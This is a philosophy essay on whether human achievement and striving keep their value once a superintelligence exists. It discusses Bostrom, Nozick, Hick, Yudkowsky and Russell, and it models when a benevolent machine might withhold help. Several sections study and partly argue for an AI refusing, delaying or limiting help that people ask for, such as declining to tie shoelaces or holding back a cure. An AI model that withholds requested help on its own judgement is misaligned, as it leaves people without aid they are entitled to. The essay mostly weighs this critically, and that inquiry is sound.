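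Smuts seems to be right about credit. Whether other people would get the result anyway matters much less in judging what someone has done than in deciding what she should do next. If a lifeguard pulls a child out of the sea while a second lifeguard is one stroke behind her, she has still saved the child's life, and it would be odd for the parents not to thank her. The second lifeguard matters much more beforehand, when the first is deciding whether to swim out or watch the rest of the beach.

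### What survives in each case

| What the machine does | Is the proof Nora's own work? | Was it difficult? | Does she give others the theorem? | Are others better off because she tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone would have asked the machine instead |
| Publishes first | Yes | Yes, though she knows the conjecture is true | No | Only if her proof teaches them something |
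| Waits as a backup | Yes | Yes, with less at stake | Yes | No, though they gain a month compared with her failing |
| Works in parallel | Yes | Yes | At least jointly | Only if her proof teaches them something |

On Bradford's and Hirji's accounts, Nora achieves something in every row because the proof was difficult, tested her ability and was her own work. On Danaher and Nyholm's overall judgement, she would also get some credit in every row, but noticeably less when the machine publishes first, because that is the only case in which she loses both her part in the valuable output and the difference she might have made to it.

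Someone like Nora, who loves mathematics, can still achieve a good deal, but John, who wants to cure people, can achieve much less if a machine has already cured them.

Nora doesn't choose which row she is in. A superintelligence could prove almost any conjecture that people can state, and only one person among billions would need to ask. The machine stays idle only if nobody asks, and it acts as a backup only if somebody makes it wait. Otherwise, it will usually have published a proof before she starts.

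## Whether people would still have reason to try

If a machine has already proved the theorem, or would prove it for anyone who asked, Nora has to decide whether to start at all. Her proof would be an achievement, but that doesn't settle whether she has reason to attempt it. Hardly anyone who owns a washing machine has a reason to take up Bradford's washboard, even if using it would be an achievement. People also have good reason to do many things that aren't achievements, such as taking their pills.

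A climber's reason to carry medicine up a mountain depends on whether anyone else is delivering it. Suppose ten people near the summit will die without the medicine, and she has a nine in ten chance of reaching them. If nobody else is going, her attempt saves nine lives on average. Now suppose a helicopter sets out too, and helicopters like it get through 999 times in 1,000. Her attempt makes a difference only if the helicopter fails and she succeeds, which happens about nine times in 10,000, so it saves 0.009 lives on average. If the climb has a one in a hundred chance of killing her, it loses more lives on average than it saves. She would deserve great credit if the helicopter crashed, but she no longer has a good reason to go for the sake of the people at the top.

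She may have other reasons. If Bradford is right, a hard climb exercises her will and rationality, which is good in itself and gives her some reason to do it. But that reason applies equally to any other mountain, including one with nobody on it.

### Aiming at what will happen anyway

Before writing about achievement gaps with Nyholm, Danaher asked in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016) what people would do with their lives if they no longer had to work. He set aside how to share the proceeds of automation. According to the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2017), Danaher concluded that people could contain the threat to meaning by developing the right technologies and relating to them in the right way.

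In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) says he wants to hasten the end of work because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. But he also thinks that automating the rest of life would cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world, which he calls the severance problem. Many philosophers hold that a meaningful life is directed at the good, the true or the beautiful. If machines make the discoveries and relieve the suffering, people can no longer advance knowledge or do much moral good. They become what Danaher calls moral patients, who receive well-being but don't bring about change.

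One reply is that trying matters more than succeeding. Some philosophers think that a life gains meaning from sincerely aiming at something valuable, whether or not the person achieves it. On this view, a doctor who looks for a cure all her life and never finds one has still lived meaningfully. If so, people could perhaps keep this source of meaning by continuing to try, even when machines outperform them.

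Knell and Rüther argue that automation would also make trying irrational. They compare people's situation to that of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a rock up a hill forever, though it rolled back down each time. People usually call his labour pointless because nothing valuable comes of it. Knell and Rüther add that, after enough repetitions, Sisyphus can't rationally intend to leave the rock at the top, because he knows it won't stay there. An intention gives life meaning only if the person has a realistic chance of carrying it out. The striving gap is that, when machines do all the work, nobody can rationally intend to contribute to its results.

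The comparison is inexact because Sisyphus never gets the result he wants, whereas in an automated world the result always arrives. Nora also has a realistic chance of succeeding if her aim is to prove the theorem herself. She is more like someone who sees that a lift button is already lit and presses it anyway. She can easily press it, but she can't sensibly do so in order to bring the lift. Knell and Rüther are therefore right that people would lose some of their intentions, but the loss is narrower than their comparison suggests. People could still intend to do difficult and valuable things, but not so that others would have the result, unless they forgot about the machine or doubted that it would work.

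Knell and Rüther think two sources of meaning would remain. One is caring for and teaching other people. They see no solid evidence that robots could be conscious or feel empathy, so they expect nursing, childcare, teaching and therapy to remain human work. A very rich society could raise standards in these fields and divide the work into small part-time jobs. The other source is understanding what others have made or discovered, for instance by studying physics or getting to know a great painting. They think modern Western culture has overrated active striving, and that understanding a hard theory takes plenty of activity anyway. They prefer a life of such understanding to a world where everyone becomes an amateur scientist or artist, since nobody would have time for all the results. They accept that people with no gift for care and little interest in art or science would have less meaningful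 lives.

Knell and Rüther are writing about machines that are merely fast and reliable. Their assumption about caring work does not hold for a superintelligence, which by definition nurses and teaches better than people do. A machine without feelings might still do everything that calms a frightened patient. The patient would have a reason to prefer a person only if he wanted someone to feel sorry for him, not just act that way.

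### What Bostrom thinks would be left

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. They then enter what he calls a post-instrumental condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. People may still want things they can't have. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. One of them is bound to be disappointed, but neither can improve his chances by working, because machines do every job better and more cheaply.

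The same would be true of unpaid projects such as educating oneself, getting fit or doing up one's home, which would all have shortcuts. Bostrom compares necessary tasks to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and asks what would give people's lives a shape without those tasks.

Lederman thinks even bringing up children may not be an exception. On the argument he describes, a machine could teach a child to read better than her parents could, and it would never lose patience. Parents who would sometimes snap at her would then be selfish to insist on doing the job themselves. Lederman isn't sure this is right. Many of the needs involved are small, and the value of helping each other with them might outweigh a machine's better performance. That seems true of minor tasks like tying a child's shoelaces, but not of serious ones like noticing that she has meningitis.

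Bostrom thinks people could still set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do, but he also argues that some real purposes would remain. In his example, a woman wants her brother to have what he wants, and he wants her to climb Everest by her own efforts. No machine can give him that, so she has a real reason to climb. Bostrom admits that the example is a bit hokey, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a similar scheme, in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs the mountain, as gimmicky.

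The scheme also has a problem if the brother wants her to climb only so that she will have a purpose, because he would be just as well off if he stopped wanting it. In Bostrom's world people can alter human nature itself, so he could easily remove the wish, and a sister who cared about him might suggest this before she risked her life. Her purpose is secure only if he has some further reason for wanting her to climb, one he wouldn't be glad to lose.

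Traditions are better examples. A family that has kept a religious festival for generations would not be continuing it if robots performed the ritual. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which nobody else can do on their behalf. Bostrom suspects that there are many such "quiet values", which people overlook while they are occupied with more urgent problems. This is hard to test, because no society has been free of urgent problems. People with comfortable pensions come closest. Many of them take up family history or go back to church, but many others watch television instead.

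The LessWrong forum post *keeping human skills alive as a source of meaning* proposes a more practical purpose. People could train as doctors or mathematicians without relying on machines, so that they could step in if the machines were ever lost. This reason doesn't depend on anyone wanting to give them something to do, and their readiness would be useful even if it were never needed, like that of a lifeboat crew that is never called out. But the reason is weaker if the risk of losing the machines is small, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at maintaining backups. Most people who train as doctors also hope to treat patients, and being ready to do so would not fulfil that hope.

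### Nozick's result machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. Many say they wouldn't, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. Nozick then imagined other machines, including a result machine, which would produce any result in the world that its user would have produced. Its users could no longer worry that they were depriving the world of their contributions. Nozick found it most disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

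Suppose a surgeon would save 200 patients next year. If she uses the result machine, the same 200 people recover while she stays at home. The patients have lost nothing, but many people would still feel that something had gone wrong in her life, because she played no part in their recovery. This is some evidence that people value producing good results as well as the results themselves.

Now suppose the machine would save 201. If the surgeon insists on operating, one person dies so that she can save the others herself. Hardly anyone would think this acceptable. Producing the result herself matters, but far less than another person's serious need. A superintelligence resembles this second machine because it does better than people at whatever they try. So the surgeon's wish to play a part gives her a reason to act only when others lose little or nothing by it.

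Nozick's original machine would also leave the surgeon a sort of influence over how many patients are saved. It saves 200 because she would have saved 200, and it would have saved more if she had been a better surgeon. She would have no such influence with a superintelligence, because its cures don't depend on her skill.

### The end of need

The surgeon has lost a way to serve others, and Lederman considers such service good in itself. He points to the same worry in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where the manager of a robot factory promises to free everyone from poverty and degrading labour, and the factory's engineer replies that there was something good in service. Lederman also discusses the young Karl Marx, who wrote in his 1844 notebooks that people fully realise their nature by producing what others need. If Marx was right, no amount of leisure could make up for the loss of work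 that others need.

Lederman finds this view tempting but rejects it, partly because most work is so unpleasant. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about leaving his job, cycling to Tibet and doing as he pleased, and it appealed to many overworked young people in China. Lederman's main argument, though, is that the pessimism reflects a strange narcissism, in which people lament the end of others' suffering because they have lost the chance to be heroes.

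This charge is fair against anyone who wants other people to go on suffering, but not against an oncologist who is delighted that nobody gets cancer any more and also sorry that she is no longer useful. Lederman himself says everyone should agree that some value would be lost. The charge also does not rebut a pessimist who has had a satisfying career and regrets the end of need only for her grandchildren's sake.

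A better answer to her is to compare what the helper gains with what the person in need suffers. Nobody would give a child leukaemia so that a doctor could have the satisfaction of curing it. Serious illness harms the patient too much for the doctor's gain to make up for it. The balance may be different for small needs. A man who can't reach his top shelf loses very little by having to ask his neighbour, and they may both enjoy the visit. So the case for ending disease and hunger is much stronger than the case for ending every way people depend on each other.

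Lederman thinks people can reasonably grieve for needed work, as the old people in the Alps do for their dialects, even if the world is better off overall. He doesn't grieve for everything that machines have replaced. In the nineteenth century, William Shanks spent years calculating a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers by hand, and by the 1940s a machine could have made it in a day. Lederman feels sad about Shanks but doesn't mourn calculation by hand. Needed work is different because it was part of who people were. He told a reader that much of the hostility to a world without work is personal grief rather than a well-founded belief that such a world would be worse.

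Lederman is right that grief is poor evidence about whether people would be better off overall. A grieving doctor knows what she has lost but may not be thinking about the illnesses she will never have. But Lederman is also judging the overall effect when he says confidently that love, friendship, art and new projects would more than outweigh the loss, and he supports this mainly by describing how good those things could be. People would also have to be able to take up these new goods, and Scripter doubts that those who have built their lives around work could.

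John Tasioulas, a professor of ethics at Oxford, doubts for a different reason that new projects would be enough. According to Big Think's *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, he considers achievement arguably the core intrinsic value of work, and he defines it as using human powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile goal. If a machine would reach the goal anyway, people may still have jobs, but the jobs may come to seem pointless. He compares them to what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing them think are unnecessary.

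In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality*, Tasioulas accepts that people should gladly leave dangerous and demeaning tasks to machines. But he values the work of nurses, plumbers and teachers for what it contributes to the common good, and he does not think games with trivial ends can replace it.

Technology executives tend to be more optimistic. Lederman quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has no doubt that future jobs will feel important to the people doing them, even if they look fake to people today. That may be true, but a job can feel important without being important. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting. But people who gave up hunting took up farming, and others needed their crops as much as they had needed the meat, whereas in a post-instrumental world nobody would need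 whatever people turned to next.

*All Play and No Work?* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Ethics, argues that work people value for its own sake, such as scientific research, philosophy and art, might become pointless for them to do if AI systems did it more efficiently. It also argues that this would be harder to put right than the automation of drudgery. People would have less incentive to do the work and might lose the skills for it. Even if they carried on, the mere existence of the AI systems would undermine the meaning and value of what they did. The paper takes this as a prima facie reason to slow down AI development.

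The claim about mere existence seems too strong, since a machine that nobody uses does not diminish Nora's proof. It is also puzzling that work valuable for its own sake should become pointless because something else does it faster. A walk with a friend does not become pointless because other people are having better walks. Perhaps research is valuable in itself only when it is a serious attempt to find something out, which is hard to make when one could simply look up the answer. This would explain why scientists have more to fear than painters, who are not usually trying to produce a picture before anyone else does.

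If slowing AI down for this reason delayed cures so that scientists could go on looking for them, patients would die for the sake of the scientists' careers, as in the case of the surgeon and the 201st patient. Delaying machines that write novels would not kill anyone, but the same systems may also find cures, so it may not be possible to delay one without the other.

Another reply is that the pessimists underestimate how much there is to do. Gregory Conti fears that AI will destroy the opportunities through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), a mathematician objects that Conti assumes machines will exhaust the possibilities for worthwhile human endeavour. This is a good reply while people are still better at some things, but a superintelligence could take away people's reason to try without exhausting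 those possibilities, by being better than people at whatever they turn to next.

The essay also suggests that people who had to work less would have more time for family, friendship, learning, art and public service. A superintelligence could run public services better than people can, but it could not be a friend someone has known for forty years.

### Results that only one person can produce

Some results require a particular person to produce them. If Anna has promised to visit her father on Sunday, sending a machine in her place does not keep her promise. In Greenberg's example, a couple may feel let down if a friend leaves a wedding speech entirely to an AI, however good the speech is. Because a machine can't produce these results on a person's behalf, that person has as much reason to try as ever.

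Whether a promise gives someone a reason to do something personally depends on what they promised. Someone who promised to make sure a friend got home can keep that promise by paying for a taxi, but not if he promised to drive the friend himself. If Anna's father mainly wanted help with his shopping, he may be happy to release her from her promise once a machine can do it. Her visits are irreplaceable only as long as he wants to see her. A single visit is usually too easy to be an achievement, but visiting every Sunday for fifteen years while his memory fails is hard.

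Parents could hand over the nappies and perhaps the reading lessons to machines without ceasing to be close to their child. No machine can give a five-year-old who loves her father a day at the beach with him. But children come to love whoever looks after them. A newborn doesn't love anyone in particular yet, so her need for her father can't be the whole reason he should bring her up. He must also think it is better for her to grow up loving him than loving a more patient machine. He has a strong argument if the machine isn't conscious, because then it could never love her back.

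In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg says it matters a lot to him whether those he talks to are conscious. Bostrom replies that people might forget about the question after a while, and that some machines might be conscious and much better company than most humans. Greenberg has a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, and he wonders whether she will feel the same next year.

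In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, the writer Clara Collier describes an emerging consensus that people will be left with relationships, and perhaps with paid jobs in what the economist Alex Imas calls the relational sector. This would make people depend on being liked. A plumber nobody likes still gets work when a pipe bursts, but someone who can offer only their company has nothing to do if nobody wants it.

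Machines might make study unnecessary, even though no one else can understand a theorem on Nora's behalf. Astral Codex Ten suggests that machines in Bostrom's utopia could alter people's brains to make them as refined as a great literary critic. If they could do the same for mathematics, Nora could understand the theorem by this evening. She would not need three years to study it, just as she would not need three years to prove it. But the machine could not make it true that she had worked the theorem out for herself. It also could not make up her mind for her, because a conclusion it put there would not be one she had reached. Lederman thinks that people would still need to weigh arguments for themselves, even if machines found all the arguments. He also mentions becoming oneself, through one's choices, tastes and sense of humour, as a job that no machine can take.

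This reply does not give people a reason to try at everything. No machine can make it true that John cured a patient, just as none can make it true that Nora worked out a proof herself. But while Anna's father wants Anna herself to visit, John's patients just want to get well. Only John has an interest in being the one who cures them, and he can't expect them to wait while he tries. Nobody else cares whether Nora works out the proof either, but nobody suffers if she does, so her own interest is reason enough.

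### How much of human achievement this saves

Philosophers who write about meaningful lives tend to use the same examples, including Einstein, Darwin, Tolstoy, van Gogh, Mother Teresa and Rosa Parks. Machines could take over most of the kind of work Einstein and Darwin did, because physicists wanted a theory of gravity and biologists wanted an account of where species come from, and it mattered little to them who supplied it. In a post-instrumental world, someone with Einstein's gifts could still enjoy working things out, but could not expect to tell anyone anything new.

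People would have somewhat more reason to keep making art. A reader may want to know how life looked to Tolstoy, and she can't learn that from someone else's novel, however good it is. But she has to care about Tolstoy first, and most unknown novelists can't count on readers caring about them. Someone writing a poem for her husband has a more secure reason to write than someone writing for strangers, because he already cares about her.

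Many of the people Mother Teresa looked after may have wanted a human being at their side, but few can have needed it to be her. Such a wish gives people in general a reason to sit with the dying, but it gives no particular person a reason to think that they must. It therefore protects the reason to try less than a need for a specific person would, though it could still be enough to motivate someone, especially if volunteers were scarce.

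Some acts of courage can't be delegated. Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus, and nobody else could have done that for her. But her reason for refusing was that the law was unjust, and if a superintelligence had made the world just, no one would need to do what she did.

The activities that survive, then, are mostly things people do for others they know, and they call more for patience and loyalty than for exceptional talent. Some are clearly achievements. Bringing up a troubled child takes years of effort and much skill, and so does staying close to a friend through a long illness, if people still have long illnesses. Many people are already prouder of their families than of anything they have done at work, and they would keep much of what they value as long as their families still wanted them.

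A surgeon who saves 200 people a year would be worse off if machines took over her work. She could still be a good daughter and a good friend, and she would have more time for both, but she was already those things while she was working as a surgeon.

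## Whether a superintelligence that values achievement would withhold help

A surgeon could keep working if the machine left some patients to her. Few people would admire a machine that let a patient die for the sake of her career, but most of what people try to do is less urgent than surgery. If achievements are good for people, a machine that cared about people might sometimes withhold help for their benefit.

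### The argument for holding back

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Achieving things is good for people in itself.
2. Some help takes away a person's chance to achieve something.
3. A benevolent agent counts that loss when it decides whether to help.
4. In some cases the loss is greater than the good the help would do.
5. A benevolent agent therefore holds back in those cases.

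Hedonists deny that achievement is good in itself, so the argument doesn't persuade them. Some help can take away a person's chance to achieve something, as when a machine publishes a proof before Nora finishes hers, but not all help does this. If a machine makes Nora's coffee, she can still prove her theorem herself. An agent that cares about people can hardly ignore something that is good for them, so most of the dispute is about whether losing a chance to achieve something is ever worse than going without the help.

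Even if it is, the agent may be able to avoid the loss without refusing to help. It could let someone try first and step in only if they fail or are in danger. The argument therefore supports refusal only where refusal is better than both this backup help and doing everything for the person.

### Three policies compared

A simple model with purely illustrative numbers makes the comparison easier. Suppose that meeting a certain need is worth N to someone, and that meeting it by her own efforts would be an achievement worth a further A. The machine always succeeds, while she succeeds unaided with probability p. The effort and worry of trying reduce the value to her by c whether or not she succeeds.

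If the machine gives full help, she gets N. If it refuses, she gets N + A when she succeeds and nothing when she fails, and loses c by trying either way, so on average she gets p(N + A) − c. With backup help she is sure of N, loses c by trying, and has a chance p of an achievement that keeps a share d of its value, between 0 and 1, so on average she gets N + pdA − c. If the backup never acts, she still causes the success herself, so d may be close to 1, but it will be lower if she can't take the attempt seriously knowing the backup is there.

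The table compares a serious need with a trivial one. In both cases A = 20, p = 0.5 and c = 5.

| Policy | Formula | Serious need (N = 100) | Trivial need (N = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | N | 100 | 1 |
| Refusal | p(N + A) − c | 55 | 5.5 |
| Backup that spoils nothing (d = 1) | N + pdA − c | 105 | 6 |
| Backup that spoils half (d = 0.5) | N + pdA − c | 100 | 1 |

Backup help beats full help whenever pdA is greater than c. With these numbers, more than half of the achievement has to survive.

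Refusal beats backup help when p(N + A) − c is greater than N + pdA − c. The cost of trying is the same on both sides and drops out, which leaves:

pA(1 − d) > (1 − p)N

The left side is the part of the achievement that a backup would spoil, multiplied by the chance of success. The right side is the need, multiplied by the chance that it goes unmet. For the serious need, the right side is 50 and the left side can't exceed 10. If a backup spoils nothing, the left side is zero, and refusing to provide one is never the better choice, however valuable the achievement is.

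Refusal does better when the person is nearly certain to succeed. The condition is p > N / (N + A(1 − d)), so if a backup spoils half of the achievement, refusal is better only if she has more than about a 91 per cent chance of meeting the serious need alone. If a backup spoiled all of the achievement, full help would be better than a backup, and refusal would beat full help only if her chance was above 87.5 per cent.

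Refusal also does better when the need is trivial. Someone stuck on the last clue of a crossword loses very little if she never finds the answer, but she may lose most of the satisfaction if she knows the answer will appear as soon as she gives up. For her, refusal is worth 5.5, while full help and a backup that spoils half the achievement are each worth 1.

The model measures needs and achievements on the same scale, which many people would reject when the need is a matter of life and death. It gives a failed attempt no value, although some philosophers think that sincere striving is worth something. Including that value would raise the value of refusal and backup equally. The model also leaves out the harm of waiting. A backup acts only after the person has tried, so if that harm exceeds 5, even a backup that takes nothing away from her achievement is worse than full help.

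### When other people are waiting

In the model, the person who would achieve something is also the person who needs help. Medical research is different, because the researcher gets the achievement while patients wait for the cure.

Suppose John is looking for a cure for a disease that affects a thousand people, and the machine already has one. A cure is worth 100 to each patient, which we can think of as forty years of healthy life. If the machine lets John try first and steps in when he fails, he gains at most 5 compared with full help. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the patients lose less than 5 in total, or 0.005 each. That is one twenty-thousandth of the value of a cure, or about seventeen and a half hours of healthy life, and the patients would probably lose more than that because medical research takes years.

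Refusal is far worse. If John has an even chance of success and nobody else will ever find the cure, his patients lose 50,000 on average. Refusal would beat full help here only if John's achievement were worth more than 100,000, which is what the cure is worth to all thousand patients together. Danaher and Nyholm think that a more valuable result makes for a greater achievement, so one could argue that his is worth more than 20, but no plausible theory of well-being gives one man's satisfaction in his career a value above 100,000.

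If machines left medicine to people, millions of doctors, nurses and researchers would have chances for achievement, and together these small gains might outweigh a few deaths. Many philosophers reject this kind of addition. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, a technician in a television station is trapped under equipment that gives him painful shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thinks they must free him, no matter how many people are watching. If he is right, the careers of any number of doctors can't justify leaving one patient to die. Anyone who does add up small gains must also count the patients, who far outnumber doctors.

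Hospitals already let trainees operate on people who might be slightly safer with a senior surgeon. The usual defence is that future patients will need surgeons after the senior ones retire. That defence fails once a machine can do every operation indefinitely. A patient could still volunteer to be treated by a person, but the machine couldn't make that choice for him.

### God as an earlier case

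Theologians discussed a similar argument long before anyone thought about superintelligence, to explain why a good and all-powerful God doesn't prevent suffering. Such an explanation is called a theodicy, and one of the best known comes from the philosopher John Hick, whose book *Philosophy of Religion* (1963) supplies the passage in *Extract 1* (2012). Hick sees the world as a place of "soul-making", where free people develop their characters by facing real difficulties. He thinks critics mistake it for a home that God built for creatures who were already complete, like a cage for a pet.

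Hick imagines a world without any pain. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, a robbed bank would refill with money, and a falling climber would float to the ground. Nobody would need to work. Courage would have no point because nothing would be dangerous, and people couldn't be generous because nobody would be in need. Gravity would have to work only some of the time, so scientists would have no lasting order to study. Hick concludes that people can develop the best kind of character only in a world with dependable laws and real chances of failure and grief.

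Hick's argument is about virtue more than achievement, but it relies on a similar judgement. According to *Soul-making and social progress* (Hemmingsen, 2019), Hick thinks virtue a person has earned through hard choices is more valuable than virtue she has from the start. He admits he can't prove this and can only hope others will agree. Someone who values climbing to a view more than seeing the same view from a helicopter is in much the same position.

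The main objection to Hick is that people suffer far more than building character requires, and very unevenly. A child who dies of cancer, for example, gets no chance to develop the character that the suffering was supposed to build. Earp (2024), in *God and the Problem of Evil*, compares three rooms that a parent might prepare for two children. The first has padded walls, endless ice cream and a television. The second has ordinary toys, including a bat that one child could use to hit the other. In the third, the parent occasionally poisons the food. Earp agrees with Hick that the padded room would be bad for children, but thinks a loving parent would choose the room with the bat rather than the one with poisoned food.

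Hemmingsen's objection is even more relevant to the case of the withheld cure. If people need adversity to earn the best kind of virtue, then a society that could almost eliminate disease and crime ought to stop before it did so. Hick could reply that people would still have accidents and quarrels, but Hemmingsen points out that on this view progress would still be desirable only up to a point. He considers that a problem for the theodicy. It would be a more serious problem for a machine that withheld a cure it could provide immediately.

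In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, Hick says that a Christian theodicy must take seriously the hope of life after death. On this view, a child who dies of cancer may go on developing elsewhere. A superintelligence that let her die could not offer her such a life. People can therefore accept everything Hick says about God and still think that a superintelligence should cure her.

Earp's distinction between the rooms is more useful than the theodicy itself. A machine can refuse to pad the walls without poisoning the food. Preventing suffering also doesn't always require the constant exceptions to the laws of nature that Hick describes. Doctors had eradicated smallpox by 1980 without any such exception.

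### Rules instead of rescues

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also argues for dependable laws, though for a different purpose. He begins with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. He used to think this foolish, because later judges know more, but then learned that one reason for the principle is to make the law predictable, so that people can plan their own lives around it. A judge who tried to produce the best outcome in every case would make planning harder.

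He sees two dangers in help from something much more intelligent than people. The help may be so strong that the outcome no longer depends on a person's choices, and people may rely on it so completely that they stop using their own strength. Some heirs with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still have plenty they could do, but no longer enough motivation to do it. In the model, this means p falls when people know a backup is available. Even if the backup spoils nothing, it is worse than full help once p drops below a quarter, because most attempts then take effort and achieve nothing.

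In Yudkowsky's example of help that is too strong, an AI wants a man to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives him $250. The man's work made no difference to what he ended up with, even though by one way of counting he earned 99.975 per cent of it. If he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given him the whole million. If the AI instead gave him $1,000,000 whatever he did, he would have his $999,750 in earnings on top. Yudkowsky suggests that this AI would help the man more but interfere with his life less, because every dollar he earned would add to his total.

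If the man earns e dollars, the first AI leaves him with e or 1,000,000, whichever is larger, while the second leaves him with e + 1,000,000. The first AI in effect taxes his first million dollars of earnings at 100 per cent. Yudkowsky worries that his view makes the man's life depend on exactly how the AI reasons. A reader of the essay suggested, more simply, that it depends on what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less.

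Backup help, like the top-up, makes up whatever the person fails to achieve, which gives some support to a lower d. It doesn't show that Nora would lose credit for a proof she wrote while a machine stood by. But she does lose the power to make things turn out badly, and with it part of her influence over how they turn out. Whether that power is worth having depends on how bad the outcome could be. An entrepreneur might want it when the risk is that her company fails, but nobody would want it when the risk is dying of appendicitis.

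The unconditional million also suggests a policy missing from the model. A machine could provide most of what someone needs whatever she does, and leave the small remainder to her. If it provides 99 of the serious need and refuses to help with the last 1, the result is worth 99 + 0.5 × (1 + 20) − 5, or 104.5. That is better than full help and almost as good as a backup that doesn't diminish her achievement. This assumes that her achievement is still worth 20 when so little depends on it, which Danaher and Nyholm would probably doubt. But the policy beats full help as long as the achievement is worth more than 11.

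Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence give people a world with better rules and then stop meddling. The rules should be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. People pray to gods, but they don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know gravity doesn't adjust itself to individuals. If the machine changed human bodies so that they no longer developed cancer, everyone could rely on the change and get on with their lives. Yudkowsky doesn't want to keep cancer as a challenge. He says that if he were trying to cure it, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI succeeded.

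The proposal works best for protections that are easy to state. A rule that nobody can have a serious accident is harder, because something has to decide what counts as serious and act in time. Another reader suggested that the better rules might be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence, in which case people would be living with a meddling god again, even if it called its interventions rules.

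Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, considers what happens when superintelligences stay and help with everything. His example is the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels that is run by machines called Minds. When people ask for something, a Mind provides it instead of telling them to work out how to get it themselves. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch even though the children are the main characters. He would like people to have the Culture's health and wealth without the Minds, and to grow gradually into Minds themselves.

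He makes an exception for people who need rescuing, and thinks one should rescue them as fast as possible. He also doubts that token roles would give people's lives meaning when a Mind could perform them better and almost instantly. His view is much less severe than Hick's, since it gives no reason to keep anyone ill.

But a superintelligence that makes this exception can't leave, because it has to watch for emergencies and decide what counts as one. A reader of the essay also argued that people need the Minds to protect them from anyone who tries to seize power, which is another reason for the Minds to stay. Even if machines kept out of people's activities, one would then always be ready to step in, so people would still have backup help, at least for the worst outcomes.

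### Machines that won't tie shoelaces

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse requests for help. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says it might decline to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do when it is time for a child to learn. In his approach, the machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. He thinks people don't want to become feeble and dependent on machines in the long run, so a machine that understood their preferences would leave some things to them, even if it didn't value achievement for its own sake.

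The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks. Parents have reason to make a child learn to tie her shoelaces because they won't always be there to help, and they have the authority to decide some things for her until she grows up. Neither reason applies to an adult and a machine that will always be there. Russell's argument therefore depends on what adults want for themselves, and many are content to do without skills they don't need.

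Russell has a more technical reason to expect restraint. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he describes assistance games, in which a machine tries to act in people's interests but treats those interests as uncertain. Machines that solve such games would defer to people and be "minimally invasive". As far as possible, they would change only the parts of the world that they were sure people wanted changed.

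Such caution might protect many achievements. A machine that wasn't sure whether mathematicians wanted an answer to Nora's conjecture would not publish one without asking. But the caution comes from uncertainty, and a clear request removes much of that uncertainty. If a telephone company asks for the theorem, the machine knows that at least one party wants it. The machine would also become less uncertain, and so less cautious, as it learned more about people. To justify refusing to tie the shoelaces, Russell must also claim that people have a lasting preference for independence that outweighs their immediate requests.

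He wants people to have that preference because he fears that the culture that rewards learning, through schools, grades and Nobel prizes, would decay quickly if learning no longer served a function. In the podcast, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and thinks they did so mostly because they had to. He mentions E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except listen to lectures. According to the podcast's introduction, children who never need to do anything might not become informed enough to know what they want from AI.

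People who can't understand their own situation can't supervise a machine or notice that it has misunderstood them, so the machine has a reason to preserve their competence even if achievement has no value in itself. This reason doesn't apply to every kind of help, because supervision depends more on understanding arguments and evidence than on tying shoelaces or solving crosswords. A machine concerned with supervision would therefore leave people different tasks than one concerned with achievement would.

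Russell doesn't claim to know how people would live in such a world. Whitworth reports in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) that Russell asked why anyone would get out of bed or go to school if machines safely ended disease and drudgery. Russell said he kept asking people to describe how such a world might work, and nobody had been able to.

### When someone asks for help

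A machine that leaves people alone until they ask doesn't override anyone's wishes. It may also refuse to help someone because that person earlier told it to. Suppose Nora tells her machine not to reveal the proof for three years, even if she begs. In the second year she is stuck and miserable, and she begs. If the machine keeps quiet, it is carrying out Nora's own plan. Ulysses made a similar arrangement when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, as do some gamblers when they ask casinos to turn them away.

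Still, people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Nora may have realised that she cares more about using the theorem than about proving it, or her mother may have fallen ill. It would be harsh to hold her to a decision she made before she knew what the work would be like. A delay might be better than an absolute refusal. The machine could give her the proof if she still wants it after a fortnight. This would keep her from giving up after one bad evening without trapping her in the project.

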